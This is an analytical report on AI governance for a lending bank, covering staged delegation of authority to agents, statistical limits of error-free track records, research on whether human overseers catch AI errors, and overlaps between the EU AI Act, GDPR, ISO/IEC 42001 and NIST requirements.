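One of the company accounts in the framework comes from Dayos, a Singapore-based software company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos first scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, subject to regular audits of a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes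 a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

This is a clear example of authority that depends on the task, but it is weak evidence that the method is safe. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, and it builds the agent platform it was using. The method's lowest tier is also questionable, because Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible. Staff can change a password again, but if the agent gave the first reset to an impostor, they can't undo the disclosure of the files he read. The lending bank should likewise ask whether it could undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

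OCBC, a Singapore banking group, is a closer comparison for the lender. At its private bank, agents read financial documents and draft memos on the source of a client's wealth. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures, drafting or checking, and starts only when a predefined workflow calls it. People check the analysis at critical points and approve the final memo. OCBC's agents make no credit decisions, so the lending frame above, with its automatic approvals up to €5,000, goes further than OCBC has.

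In Tencent's coding agent, how long an approval lasts depends on the action. The agent can read files freely, but permission to edit them expires at the end of the session. Permission for a type of system command can be permanent within a project, but the agent has to ask again if a later command looks riskier than the ones its user approved. A bank needs a similar safeguard, so that permission to email an applicant about a payslip doesn't become permission to email her a refusal.

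### Authority that shifts without a decision

A frame records what the bank had decided when it was written. In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) focus more on what happens afterwards, and propose tracking an AI system along three dimensions: decision authority (who actually decides), process autonomy (how far the system runs without people) and accountability (who answers for the results). A fixed label doesn't show changes in any of them. In one of their examples, lenders introduced credit-scoring algorithms as decision support, but reviewers deferred to the scores more and more until the algorithms were in effect making the decisions.

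They also describe four thresholds at which oversight should change:

- from verification to delegation, when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples
- from process to outcome, when understanding how the system works is no longer enough and reviewers must test its results
- from information to authority, when recommendations turn into decisions
- from individual to collective, when the joint behaviour of several systems matters more than that of any one

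The bank could track how often officers override the agent to detect whether they have begun to treat its proposals as authoritative rather than as information. Suppose officers changed 12% of the agent's proposed refusals in January and 2% in June. Either the agent improved or the officers stopped checking. Before giving the agent any more authority, the bank should do a blind reassessment of a random sample of cases to find out which.

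Engin and Hand suggest keeping the AI Act's risk tiers to set minimum requirements and using tracking to adjust oversight within each tier. They also warn that rules which change too quickly confuse the people who must follow them. The main weakness of their proposal, which they acknowledge, is that there is no standard way to measure a system's position on the three dimensions. Until someone develops one, a bank may realise only afterwards that it has crossed a threshold.

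### How much authority an error-free record should earn

Many of these writers would let an agent's authority grow as it proves reliable, but they rarely specify how much proof is enough. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) set out four stages, from an assistant that only makes recommendations to an agent that works largely alone within set policies. They want each move to depend on demonstrated reliability, but they don't say how many successful cases it would require. Their worked example, an email agent for customer service, illustrates the framework but doesn't test it.

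In a hypothetical medical example, an AI system could issue new acne prescriptions, choosing only from a short list of creams. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. The short list works as a frame, and the schedule gradually shifts the physician's role from approving each output to auditing.

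Suppose the physician finds no errors in the first n patients. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, an error-free run of length n would occur less than 5% of the time.

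The calculation assumes that the physician notices every error. If she notices only a share d of them, the bound rises to about 3/(d × n):

| Cases with no error found | Bound if reviewers notice every error | Bound if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A perfect record after 100 patients is thus compatible with three wrong prescriptions in every hundred. That may be acceptable for acne creams from a short list, especially as the physician will keep reviewing the next 400 cases. It would be much less acceptable for loans, because even at an error rate of 0.6%, a bank that refuses 100 applicants a day would wrongly refuse about three a week.

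The rule also assumes that later cases resemble the earlier ones and that the system stays the same. If none of the first 500 patients has a particular rare skin condition, their results don't show how the system would handle it. The count should restart with each new version of the model. Rare but serious errors can also go unnoticed. A system that makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases has about a 61% chance of getting through 500 without one.

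The count must start at a point fixed in advance. Suppose the lending bank restarts it after every error and widens the agent's authority as soon as the agent makes 100 correct decisions in a row. An agent that is wrong 3% of the time would reach 100 after about 670 applications on average, which is less than two days' work at this bank. The bank would therefore learn very little from the error-free run.

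A small weekly sample also cannot reliably detect a decline. Suppose the acne system treats 200 patients a week and the physician checks 20 of them. If the error rate rose to 5%, a given week's sample would have a 36% chance of containing no errors. Several weeks of results combined would be more informative than a single week's.

In Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the concern is instead how far permission spreads. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system may renew existing prescriptions but may not issue new ones, handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported in January that people would oversee the early renewals and that the system would eventually run on its own unless it escalated a case.

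In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello considers most of the 190 medications in that pilot low-risk but warns of scope creep, in which approval of one use soon leads to a much larger role for AI. By then the state had already allowed another company to renew some psychiatric medications. That extension may have been reasonable, but a good record on renewals would be weak evidence for letting a system issue new prescriptions. A system like the imagined acne prescriber has to choose the medication itself, not just check whether a doctor's earlier choice still suits the patient.

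The bank could adapt the acne system's schedule for its small automatic approvals, but it would need more than a count of cases. It might reach 500 approvals within a week or two, long before most bad loans showed up as missed payments. If 5% of those borrowers were self-employed, the bank would have only 25 such cases, and the upper bound on their error rate would be about 12%. It should therefore count important groups separately and wait for some repayment results before it loosens the checks. It should also decide in advance what would make it tighten them again, such as a serious error, a new version of the model or a jump in complaints.

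## Whether human overseers catch errors

A rule that a loan officer must review every AI refusal before it takes effect helps applicants only if the officer notices which refusals are wrong. The reviews in a governance programme, the overseers that the AI Act requires and the reconsideration that a rejected applicant can request all depend on the same ability. If people can't spot the errors, these safeguards will tend to fail on the same applications.

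### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people mostly lack the ability to catch algorithms' errors. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including 23 laws and bills, and found three approaches. Some documents restrict decisions that software makes alone, some let a person depart from the software's advice, and some require the person's involvement to be "meaningful". He defines oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a single prediction, as when a judge decides whether to follow a defendant's risk score.

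In his view, none of the three reliably protects the people affected. A token reviewer can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions. Letting officials override the advice often makes matters worse. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were.

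Green objects to the usual tests of "meaningful" involvement because the judges already had authority to override the algorithm, explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than their staff, but then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which is harder than making them.

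Green's other main complaint is that an oversight requirement makes bad systems look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, so it has to be good enough to do that.

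He would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show in a written report that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the chosen algorithm has passed rigorous tests, and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The agency would have to publish the report and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

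Green would rely mostly or entirely on an algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. A bank that followed his advice might find that its loan officers make repayment predictions worse, and remove them from the decision. It would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, so the law could require human review even where the bank had found that review reduces accuracy.

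### Bankers and recruiters with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the experiment closest to the loan officer's position. The researchers first had 528 members of the public play applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" model left them out.

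Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals chose without a model's help, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. The researchers told those who saw grades which model had produced them, and warned the generic model's group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

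The professionals followed the fair and generic models to the same extent. Those who chose without a model favoured women. The fair model removed that preference but did not reduce bias based on nationality. The generic model led participants to discriminate against both women and Italians. The biased advice affected their choices even though they had been explicitly warned and were completely free to disagree.

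Although the professionals absorbed some of the bias, they ignored much of the useful advice. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

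The experiment's design limits what a bank can infer from it. The sums were small, nobody received a real loan, and participants earned money for picking applicants who performed well, not for being fair. A participant who followed the generic model because it predicted better was responding to that incentive. But real banks also reward performance. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

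### Caseworkers and benefit rules

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules without looking anything up. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

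Good suggestions helped a great deal. Caseworkers with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate got about 76% right. To isolate the effect of a bad suggestion, Gosciak and colleagues looked at 35 questions, mostly hard ones, for which some participants had seen a wrong suggestion:

| What the caseworker saw | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| No suggestion | 38% |
| A correct suggestion | 72.9% |
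| A wrong suggestion | 18.5% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Many of these caseworkers would have answered correctly without a suggestion. But they also rejected a lot of good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers with a chatbot that was always correct still got only 65% right. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau", because people's results stop keeping up as the chatbot gets better.

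Both mistakes probably happened because the caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or practically nothing. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI raised accuracy overall, but the 26 students who did worse with it rated it as influential, as did the 65 who improved. A loan officer's feeling that the score "usually helps" is therefore poor evidence that it does.

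### Doctors with planted errors

In an earlier experiment, very experienced radiologists caught more wrong AI suggestions than inexperienced ones did, but they still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

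*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a chatbot improved physicians' diagnoses. According to figures in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Access made almost no difference to their scores even though the chatbot working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

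One possible explanation was that the physicians had never learned to use such a tool. A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

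Physicians who saw clean recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who saw the planted errors averaged 73.3%. These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three clean cases, the errors lowered scores on the altered ones by about 23 points. The physicians were therefore still vulnerable to chatbot errors after 20 hours of training. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot with errors is worse than none.

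Newer research has tried changing what the reviewer sees. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the six-case design with 72 trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models of the recommendation's accuracy. This group scored 7.6 points higher, although the plausible range (1.4 to 13.9 points) runs from trivial to large.

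That is one of the more encouraging results, but the three other models may explain part of it. If they detected the planted errors, the physicians only had to notice a red light. Real errors might be harder to catch, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake and all show green.

### How far the experiments apply to real work

A fair objection to this research is that participants often have little reason to try. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine gave online gig workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticizes most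 experiments for using artificial checking tasks.

The objection weakens the older evidence more than the newer. Gosciak and colleagues tested caseworkers on benefit rules, the Pakistani trial tested physicians on diagnosis, and both studies found large effects. Still, both kept participants from doing things they could do at work, where a caseworker can look up a rule and a loan officer can phone the applicant.

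The experiments may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Half of the cases in the medical trials contained planted errors, whereas a good credit model might be wrong in one file out of 50. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at passive monitoring over long periods, so an officer who catches 40% of frequent errors might catch a smaller share of rare ones.

Agents introduce errors that people see only if they look in the right place. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, but how often they detected defects varied substantially. The loan officer could fail in the same way if the agent had dropped a tax return from the file, and a log of her clicks would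 still make her look like an excellent overseer.

### Reviews that removed errors

Human reviewers sometimes catch most errors. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The errors were common, and the clinicians had been in the room, so they knew for themselves what the patient had said. Omissions remained hard to spot, and in a simulation clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

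Green acknowledges a counterexample to his thesis. An evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that child welfare staff had overridden many of the errors made by an algorithm that screens reports of possible neglect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of several agent systems that performed better with a person involved than alone.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives a rare count, from working scientists, of who caught errors. In three experiments, the human caught 18%, 8% and 18% of the corrected errors, excluding those caught by whoever made them. The AI agents caught most of the rest. They tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether results made physical sense. These percentages cover only errors that were caught, so they don't show how many were missed.

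In the speech and X-ray examples, the person had information that the software lacked. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern across earlier experiments. Combining people and AI tended to improve results where the people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. On average, the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics quotes, also found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

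Much of that research used systems weaker than today's. As models improve, they outperform people on average at more kinds of work, and adding a human reviewer to such work has tended to make the results worse.

### The error rate after review

Three quantities determine whether a review reduces the number of wrong decisions. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The errors after review are the ones she missed plus the ones she added:

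error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the bank's system handles 400 applications a day and is wrong in 2% of them. That makes 8 wrong decisions and 392 correct ones. If the officers catch 40% of the errors, they correct 3.2 a day on average and miss 4.8. If they also override 5% of the correct decisions, they add 19.6 errors. The daily total is then 24.4 wrong decisions, which raises the error rate from 2% to 6.1%.

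The same officers would have been useful with a worse system:

| Error rate before review | Error rate after review (d = 40%, f = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16% |
| 10% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 7.8% |
| 2% | 6.1% |
| 0.5% | 5.3% |

Review reduces errors only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. If e is the model's error rate, d is the share of its errors that officers correct, and f is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly override, then e × d must be greater than (1 − e) × f. This means e must exceed f/(d + f), which is 11.1% for these officers. When the supplier improves the model, the officers have fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to wrongly override, so their review becomes less useful even if they are as good at their jobs as before. If the model's error rate were 2%, an officer who caught every error but still overrode one correct decision in 20 would raise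 the bank's error rate to 4.9%.

The food stamp experiment allows a rough check with real people. Caseworkers answered correctly 18.5% of the time after wrong suggestions and incorrectly 27.1% of the time after correct ones. If these figures stand for d and f, a chatbot that errs 15% of the time would lead to an error rate of about 35% after their review. That is probably too pessimistic, since those questions were unusually hard. Even over the whole test, though, caseworkers with chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate got 73.2% right, which was much better than colleagues without a chatbot but worse than the chatbots themselves.

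Telling the officers to be more suspicious won't necessarily help. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person must distinguish real signs of trouble from noise. People who step in more readily catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Under the standard model of such tasks, with normally distributed evidence, an officer who catches 40% of errors and overrides 5% of correct decisions could raise her catch rate to 70% only by overriding about 19% of correct decisions. The error rate would then be 19.5%.

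Under the same model, she could at best lower the error rate from 2% to 1.99%, by intervening in about six files out of 10,000. To lower it further, she needs better evidence, such as a call to the applicant or a document the model wasn't given.

### Unequal harms and repeated faults

The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but they often aren't. In the bank's example, the officers correct 0.8% of all decisions and introduce errors into 4.9%. If each error they catch would have done more than about six times the harm of each error they add, the review reduces total harm even though it triples the number of errors. This could easily be true of an insulin pump, where an uncaught error might kill someone and a false alarm means an extra blood test. It is less obvious for consumer loans, since a wrongful refusal hurts an applicant, while a bad approval can hurt both the bank and a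 borrower who can't repay.

The bank can also have an override send the file to a colleague with more time, rather than reverse the decision. A false alarm then adds half an hour of work instead of causing a wrong outcome, and f depends on the colleague's mistakes, which should be fewer. At these rates, though, the officers would refer about 23 files a day, and only about three would contain a real error.

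The formula also treats each file separately, so it leaves out one of the better reasons to keep reviewers. Even officers who do more harm than good on single files could expose a fault that affects hundreds of people, as long as somebody collects their objections. Suppose the model is wrong for 20% of self-employed applicants and 1% of everyone else, and 5% of applicants are self-employed. The overall error rate is still about 2%. The same officers would object to 12% of decisions on self-employed applicants and about 5% of the others. After 500 self-employed applicants, or five weeks at this bank, the model's owner would have about 60 objections where she expected 27, a gap far too large to be chance.

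An error rate leaves out some effects of human review. Reviews take time that the bank could spend testing the model, and people may value being heard even if the outcome doesn't change. The formula also works only if everyone can eventually agree on which decisions were wrong, but for most of the people it refuses, a bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

### Conditions that overseers need

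Some researchers accept much of this evidence but draw a different conclusion from Green's. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the research as mixed, and try to define what an overseer needs in order to reduce risk. They propose four conditions:

| Condition | What it means | How a loan officer might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Her manager routinely reverses her overrides |
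| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Nothing on her screen shows that a tax return is missing |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | She is on the sixtieth dull file of the day |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her bonus depends on how many files she closes |

Sterz and colleagues hold that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with the right intentions. This is relevant to Green's worry about scapegoats. If the bank gives an officer no time or information, she cannot be an effective overseer on this account, and it would be unfair to blame her for the outcome.

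The conditions help to explain the experiments. The Joint Research Centre's participants were free to overrule a biased model, but their pay gave them little reason to because the model predicted well. The caseworkers presumably wanted to answer correctly but couldn't recognise a wrong suggestion. But the account doesn't fully answer Green. Almost by definition, a person who knows a decision is wrong, wants to correct it and is able to will correct it. Green argues that people rarely know when a decision is wrong, and that somebody should prove otherwise before relying on them.

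Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring further into whether the right information is available, whether the overseer notices it and whether she interprets it correctly. The missing tax return is a failure of availability, which more training for the officer would not fix. Missing a warning because it is in small grey type is a failure of detection. Intervening then requires a capable overseer and an action that is feasible at the time.

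They also separate three standards of success. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means finding bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy, the most demanding standard, requires people to correct errors and leave good outputs alone well enough that they and the system together outperform either alone. The bank's officers catch 40% of errors but fall well short of synergy. For some tasks, a bank could reasonably plan for handover alone, with officers taking the cases that the model cannot handle.

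The strongest point in Gaube and colleagues' reply to Green is that oversight has layers. Green's evidence concerns only the real-time layer, but the self-employed applicants in the example would depend on the systemic and compliance layers, where someone can change the model or insist on a change. Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They have not shown that organisations using the template catch more errors.

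In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the usual picture of one person facing one system is part of the problem, because a professional's expertise depends on relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people whom the decisions affect. A confident score may discourage a loan officer from asking a colleague about an odd file. Over time, the officer may lose both the skill and the habit of disagreement needed to oversee the model. Banks also wants developers to study how professionals work together, rather than consult a single expert.

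This is a plausible account of something the experiments leave out, since nearly all of them test people one at a time. It is still a theory, and colleagues may share a mistake instead of correcting it. A bank could test part of it cheaply by having pairs of officers discuss a sample of difficult files and comparing their results with those of officers who worked alone.

### Which failures better design could fix

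The easiest change is probably to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians who saw the suggestion before forming their own judgment became noticeably more likely to defer to it. Green himself considers this change promising. The bank could hide the score until the officer has recorded her view of the file. This takes longer because she has to assess the application properly, but a review without that assessment was unlikely to be worth much.

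The effort needed to correct an error also affects whether people correct it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Many banks ask officers for a written reason for departing from the score but not for agreeing with it. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the extra work of disagreeing.

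A system can also be better at choosing which cases to send to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the software decides, and if it has several, a person picks from the set. For certain tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate. Officers would spend their time on the uncertain cases and have few chances to wrongly override the model's high-confidence decisions. But a model can be wrong about a whole group even when its confidence is high, so the bank would still need to check a random sample of the cases the software decides alone.

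Explanations have a poorer record of helping people catch errors. Besides the studies that Green cites, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. An explanation of a score of 620 might still help the officer answer an applicant's questions, but the bank shouldn't count on it to reveal errors.

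Better screen design cannot fix other failures. If the model has all the information the officer has and makes better judgments from it, no page layout will make her a good check on it. If the bank rewards speed, her bonus gives her a reason to ignore even a better warning. As Green argues, even a perfect overseer could not justify a system that is unjust when it works as intended; she would only make it harder to oppose. Whether the system is just is a question for whoever decides whether to use it.

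The same article in The Parliament Magazine calls for mandatory tests of human oversight. The draft European standard's tests for automation bias would apply mainly to suppliers, but a bank could estimate its own d and f. To estimate d, it might slip 20 invented applications with known errors into each week's 2,000 files. After five weeks it would have 100 test cases, enough to measure the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. To estimate f, it could have several hundred random files reassessed blind. If f were 5% and the model's error rate 2%, the bank should have officers refer doubtful files to a colleague instead of reversing decisions alone.

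## Where the requirements duplicate each other

Testing loan officers with invented applications takes staff time. At many banks, the people who would run such tests probably also write the risk and impact assessments and training records that frameworks and laws call for. If several of those documents contain the same material, the bank could write it once and use the time saved to check whether its oversight works.

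### Five pieces of work for the scoring model

A bank that buys its scoring model and lends in the EU might work under four instruments at once. It chooses to follow the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the GDPR already binds it, and the AI Act's duties for credit scoring start in December 2027. All four touch on the same five pieces of work:

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act | GDPR |
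|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | Identify and measure the model's risks in context | Assess AI risks and plan how to treat them | The supplier runs a risk management system (Article 9); the bank monitors the model in use (Article 26) | Match safeguards to the risk to people (Articles 24 and 32) |
| **Impact assessment** | Describe likely effects on people and groups | Assess effects on people and society | The bank assesses effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | The bank assesses the impact on data protection (Article 35) |
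| **Oversight procedure** | Document it in line with company policy | Allocate AI roles; guidance suggests a reviewer | The supplier makes oversight possible (Article 14); the bank assigns people (Article 26) | Offer human intervention after certain automated decisions (Article 22) |
| **Logs** | Monitor the model in use, in whatever form suits | Adopt a control on event logs, or justify leaving it out | The model records events automatically (Article 12); the bank keeps the logs (Article 26) | Keep a register of processing (Article 30) and delete personal data when no longer needed (Article 5) |
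| **Staff training** | Train staff and check their proficiency | Make sure staff are competent and aware | Assign trained overseers (Article 26) and support AI literacy (Article 4) | The data protection officer's tasks include staff training (Article 39) |

Some of these duties fall on different companies. The risk management system in Article 9 is the supplier's job, so the bank neither owes it nor can carry it out on the supplier's behalf. For the work that does fall to the bank, some evidence carries over and some doesn't:

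| | Evidence the bank can reuse | What it must add | What only looks alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | Test results, known weaknesses, repayment figures by group | The Act's high-risk label, whatever the bank's own rating | A low risk of losses for the bank and a low risk of harm to applicants |
| **Impact assessment** | A description of the lending process, the people affected and the likely harms | For the GDPR, whether the processing is necessary and proportionate; for the Act, how long and how often the bank will use the model | A data leak and a wrongful refusal, if both appear only as "harm to the applicant" |
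| **Oversight procedure** | The officer's role, authority and instructions for overriding a score | The supplier's oversight measures; a way for rejected applicants to reach a person | Monitoring the model and hearing an appeal |
| **Logs** | One record of each input, score, model version and final decision | A retention period that satisfies both laws | The GDPR's register, which lists kinds of processing and no individual scores |
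| **Staff training** | Attendance records and tests on interpreting scores | This model's weaknesses, automation bias and the handling of applicants' data | A general course on AI |

Facts about the model are the easiest to reuse. If testing on 2,000 self-employed applicants shows that the model refuses too many of them, that result belongs in a NIST measurement, an ISO audit file and both impact assessments. Procedures are harder to share because they set out who does what for whom. One officer could both monitor the model and hear appeals, but a procedure that covers only monitoring gives rejected applicants no one to appeal to.

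Training records are easy to mistake for each other. A certificate from a two-hour AI course might count towards general AI literacy, but it wouldn't show that the officer knows what a score of 620 means or where the model is weak.

The AI Act requires the bank to keep logs for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. But the GDPR prohibits the bank from keeping personal data for longer than it needs. A single log can satisfy both laws, but the bank has to choose a deletion date it can justify.

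### Dhiman's reconciliation and where it breaks down

A crosswalk is a table that matches one framework's requirements to another's. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that most crosswalks treat the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act as more interchangeable than they are. He proposes a single library of controls in eight domains, including data governance, human oversight and monitoring. Each control links to its source in each instrument and to the evidence that the organisation has carried it out.

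He also compares the three instruments on five layers: their purpose, what they govern, how they treat risk, which controls they contain and what evidence they produce. The bank can trace a principle down through these layers. The principle that lending should not discriminate would lead to a fairness policy, then to a method for measuring bias, then to the Act's requirements on training data, and then to a written evaluation of the model. An auditor who starts from the evaluation can follow the links back up to find out why the bank did the evaluation. When lawmakers move a deadline, as they did in July 2026, the bank updates only one entry.

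Dhiman applies the scheme to a financial institution that deploys a credit-scoring system. The institution lists the system in its inventory, labels it high-risk, chooses a shared set of controls, decides what evidence to keep, and monitors for drift. One set of documents would then serve certification, internal governance and legal conformity. This works less well for a bank that buys its model, because conformity assessment under the Act is the provider's job and the bank can't write the provider's technical documentation.

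The more valuable part of the paper is Dhiman's account of where the reconciliation fails. One difficulty is legal status. Dhiman calls it "a category error with liability consequences" to treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of compliance with the law. The penalties differ accordingly. A bank that fails an ISO audit may lose its certificate and some customers, while under the Act as adopted in 2024, breaching Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (Dhiman's own table gives 7%, which is the ceiling for prohibited uses of AI.)

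The instruments also govern different things. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation, the NIST framework covers the work of managing risk, and the AI Act covers particular systems and the companies that supply or use them. A bank-wide policy on data quality might satisfy an ISO control without showing that the training data for the bank's scoring model included enough self-employed people. Requirements therefore rarely match one to one. A single ISO control may need separate evidence for each high-risk system, and one article of the Act may correspond to several controls.

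Finally, the three documents define risk differently. The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, whereas the NIST framework has the bank measure risk in context, and ISO/IEC 42001 has it assess risk as part of running the organisation. A well-tested model for small loans could therefore be high-risk in law but low-risk by the bank's measurements. Dhiman would record every rating and never average them. This seems right, since a bank that merged "high" and "low" into "medium" might wrongly decide that a legal duty didn't apply.

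Even a careful crosswalk can get human oversight wrong. One pairs Article 14 of the AI Act with "Annex A oversight controls" in ISO/IEC 42001, which only recommends a reviewer with the power to override. Glacis, a compliance vendor, goes further and rates the match between Article 14 and Annex A.9, which is about using AI systems responsibly, as "High Alignment". A bank that relied on that rating could wrongly assume it had met the legal requirement.

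### Why the EU cited EN 18286 and not ISO/IEC 42001

Dhiman sees harmonised standards as the only formal link between voluntary standards and the law. The first, EN 18286:2026, sets requirements for the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, when Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

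European standardisers wrote their own draft standard, prEN 18286, although ISO/IEC 42001 had a head start of more than two years and CEN has adopted it as a European standard. They did so because the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully align with the final text of the AI Act, according to adamleonsmith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

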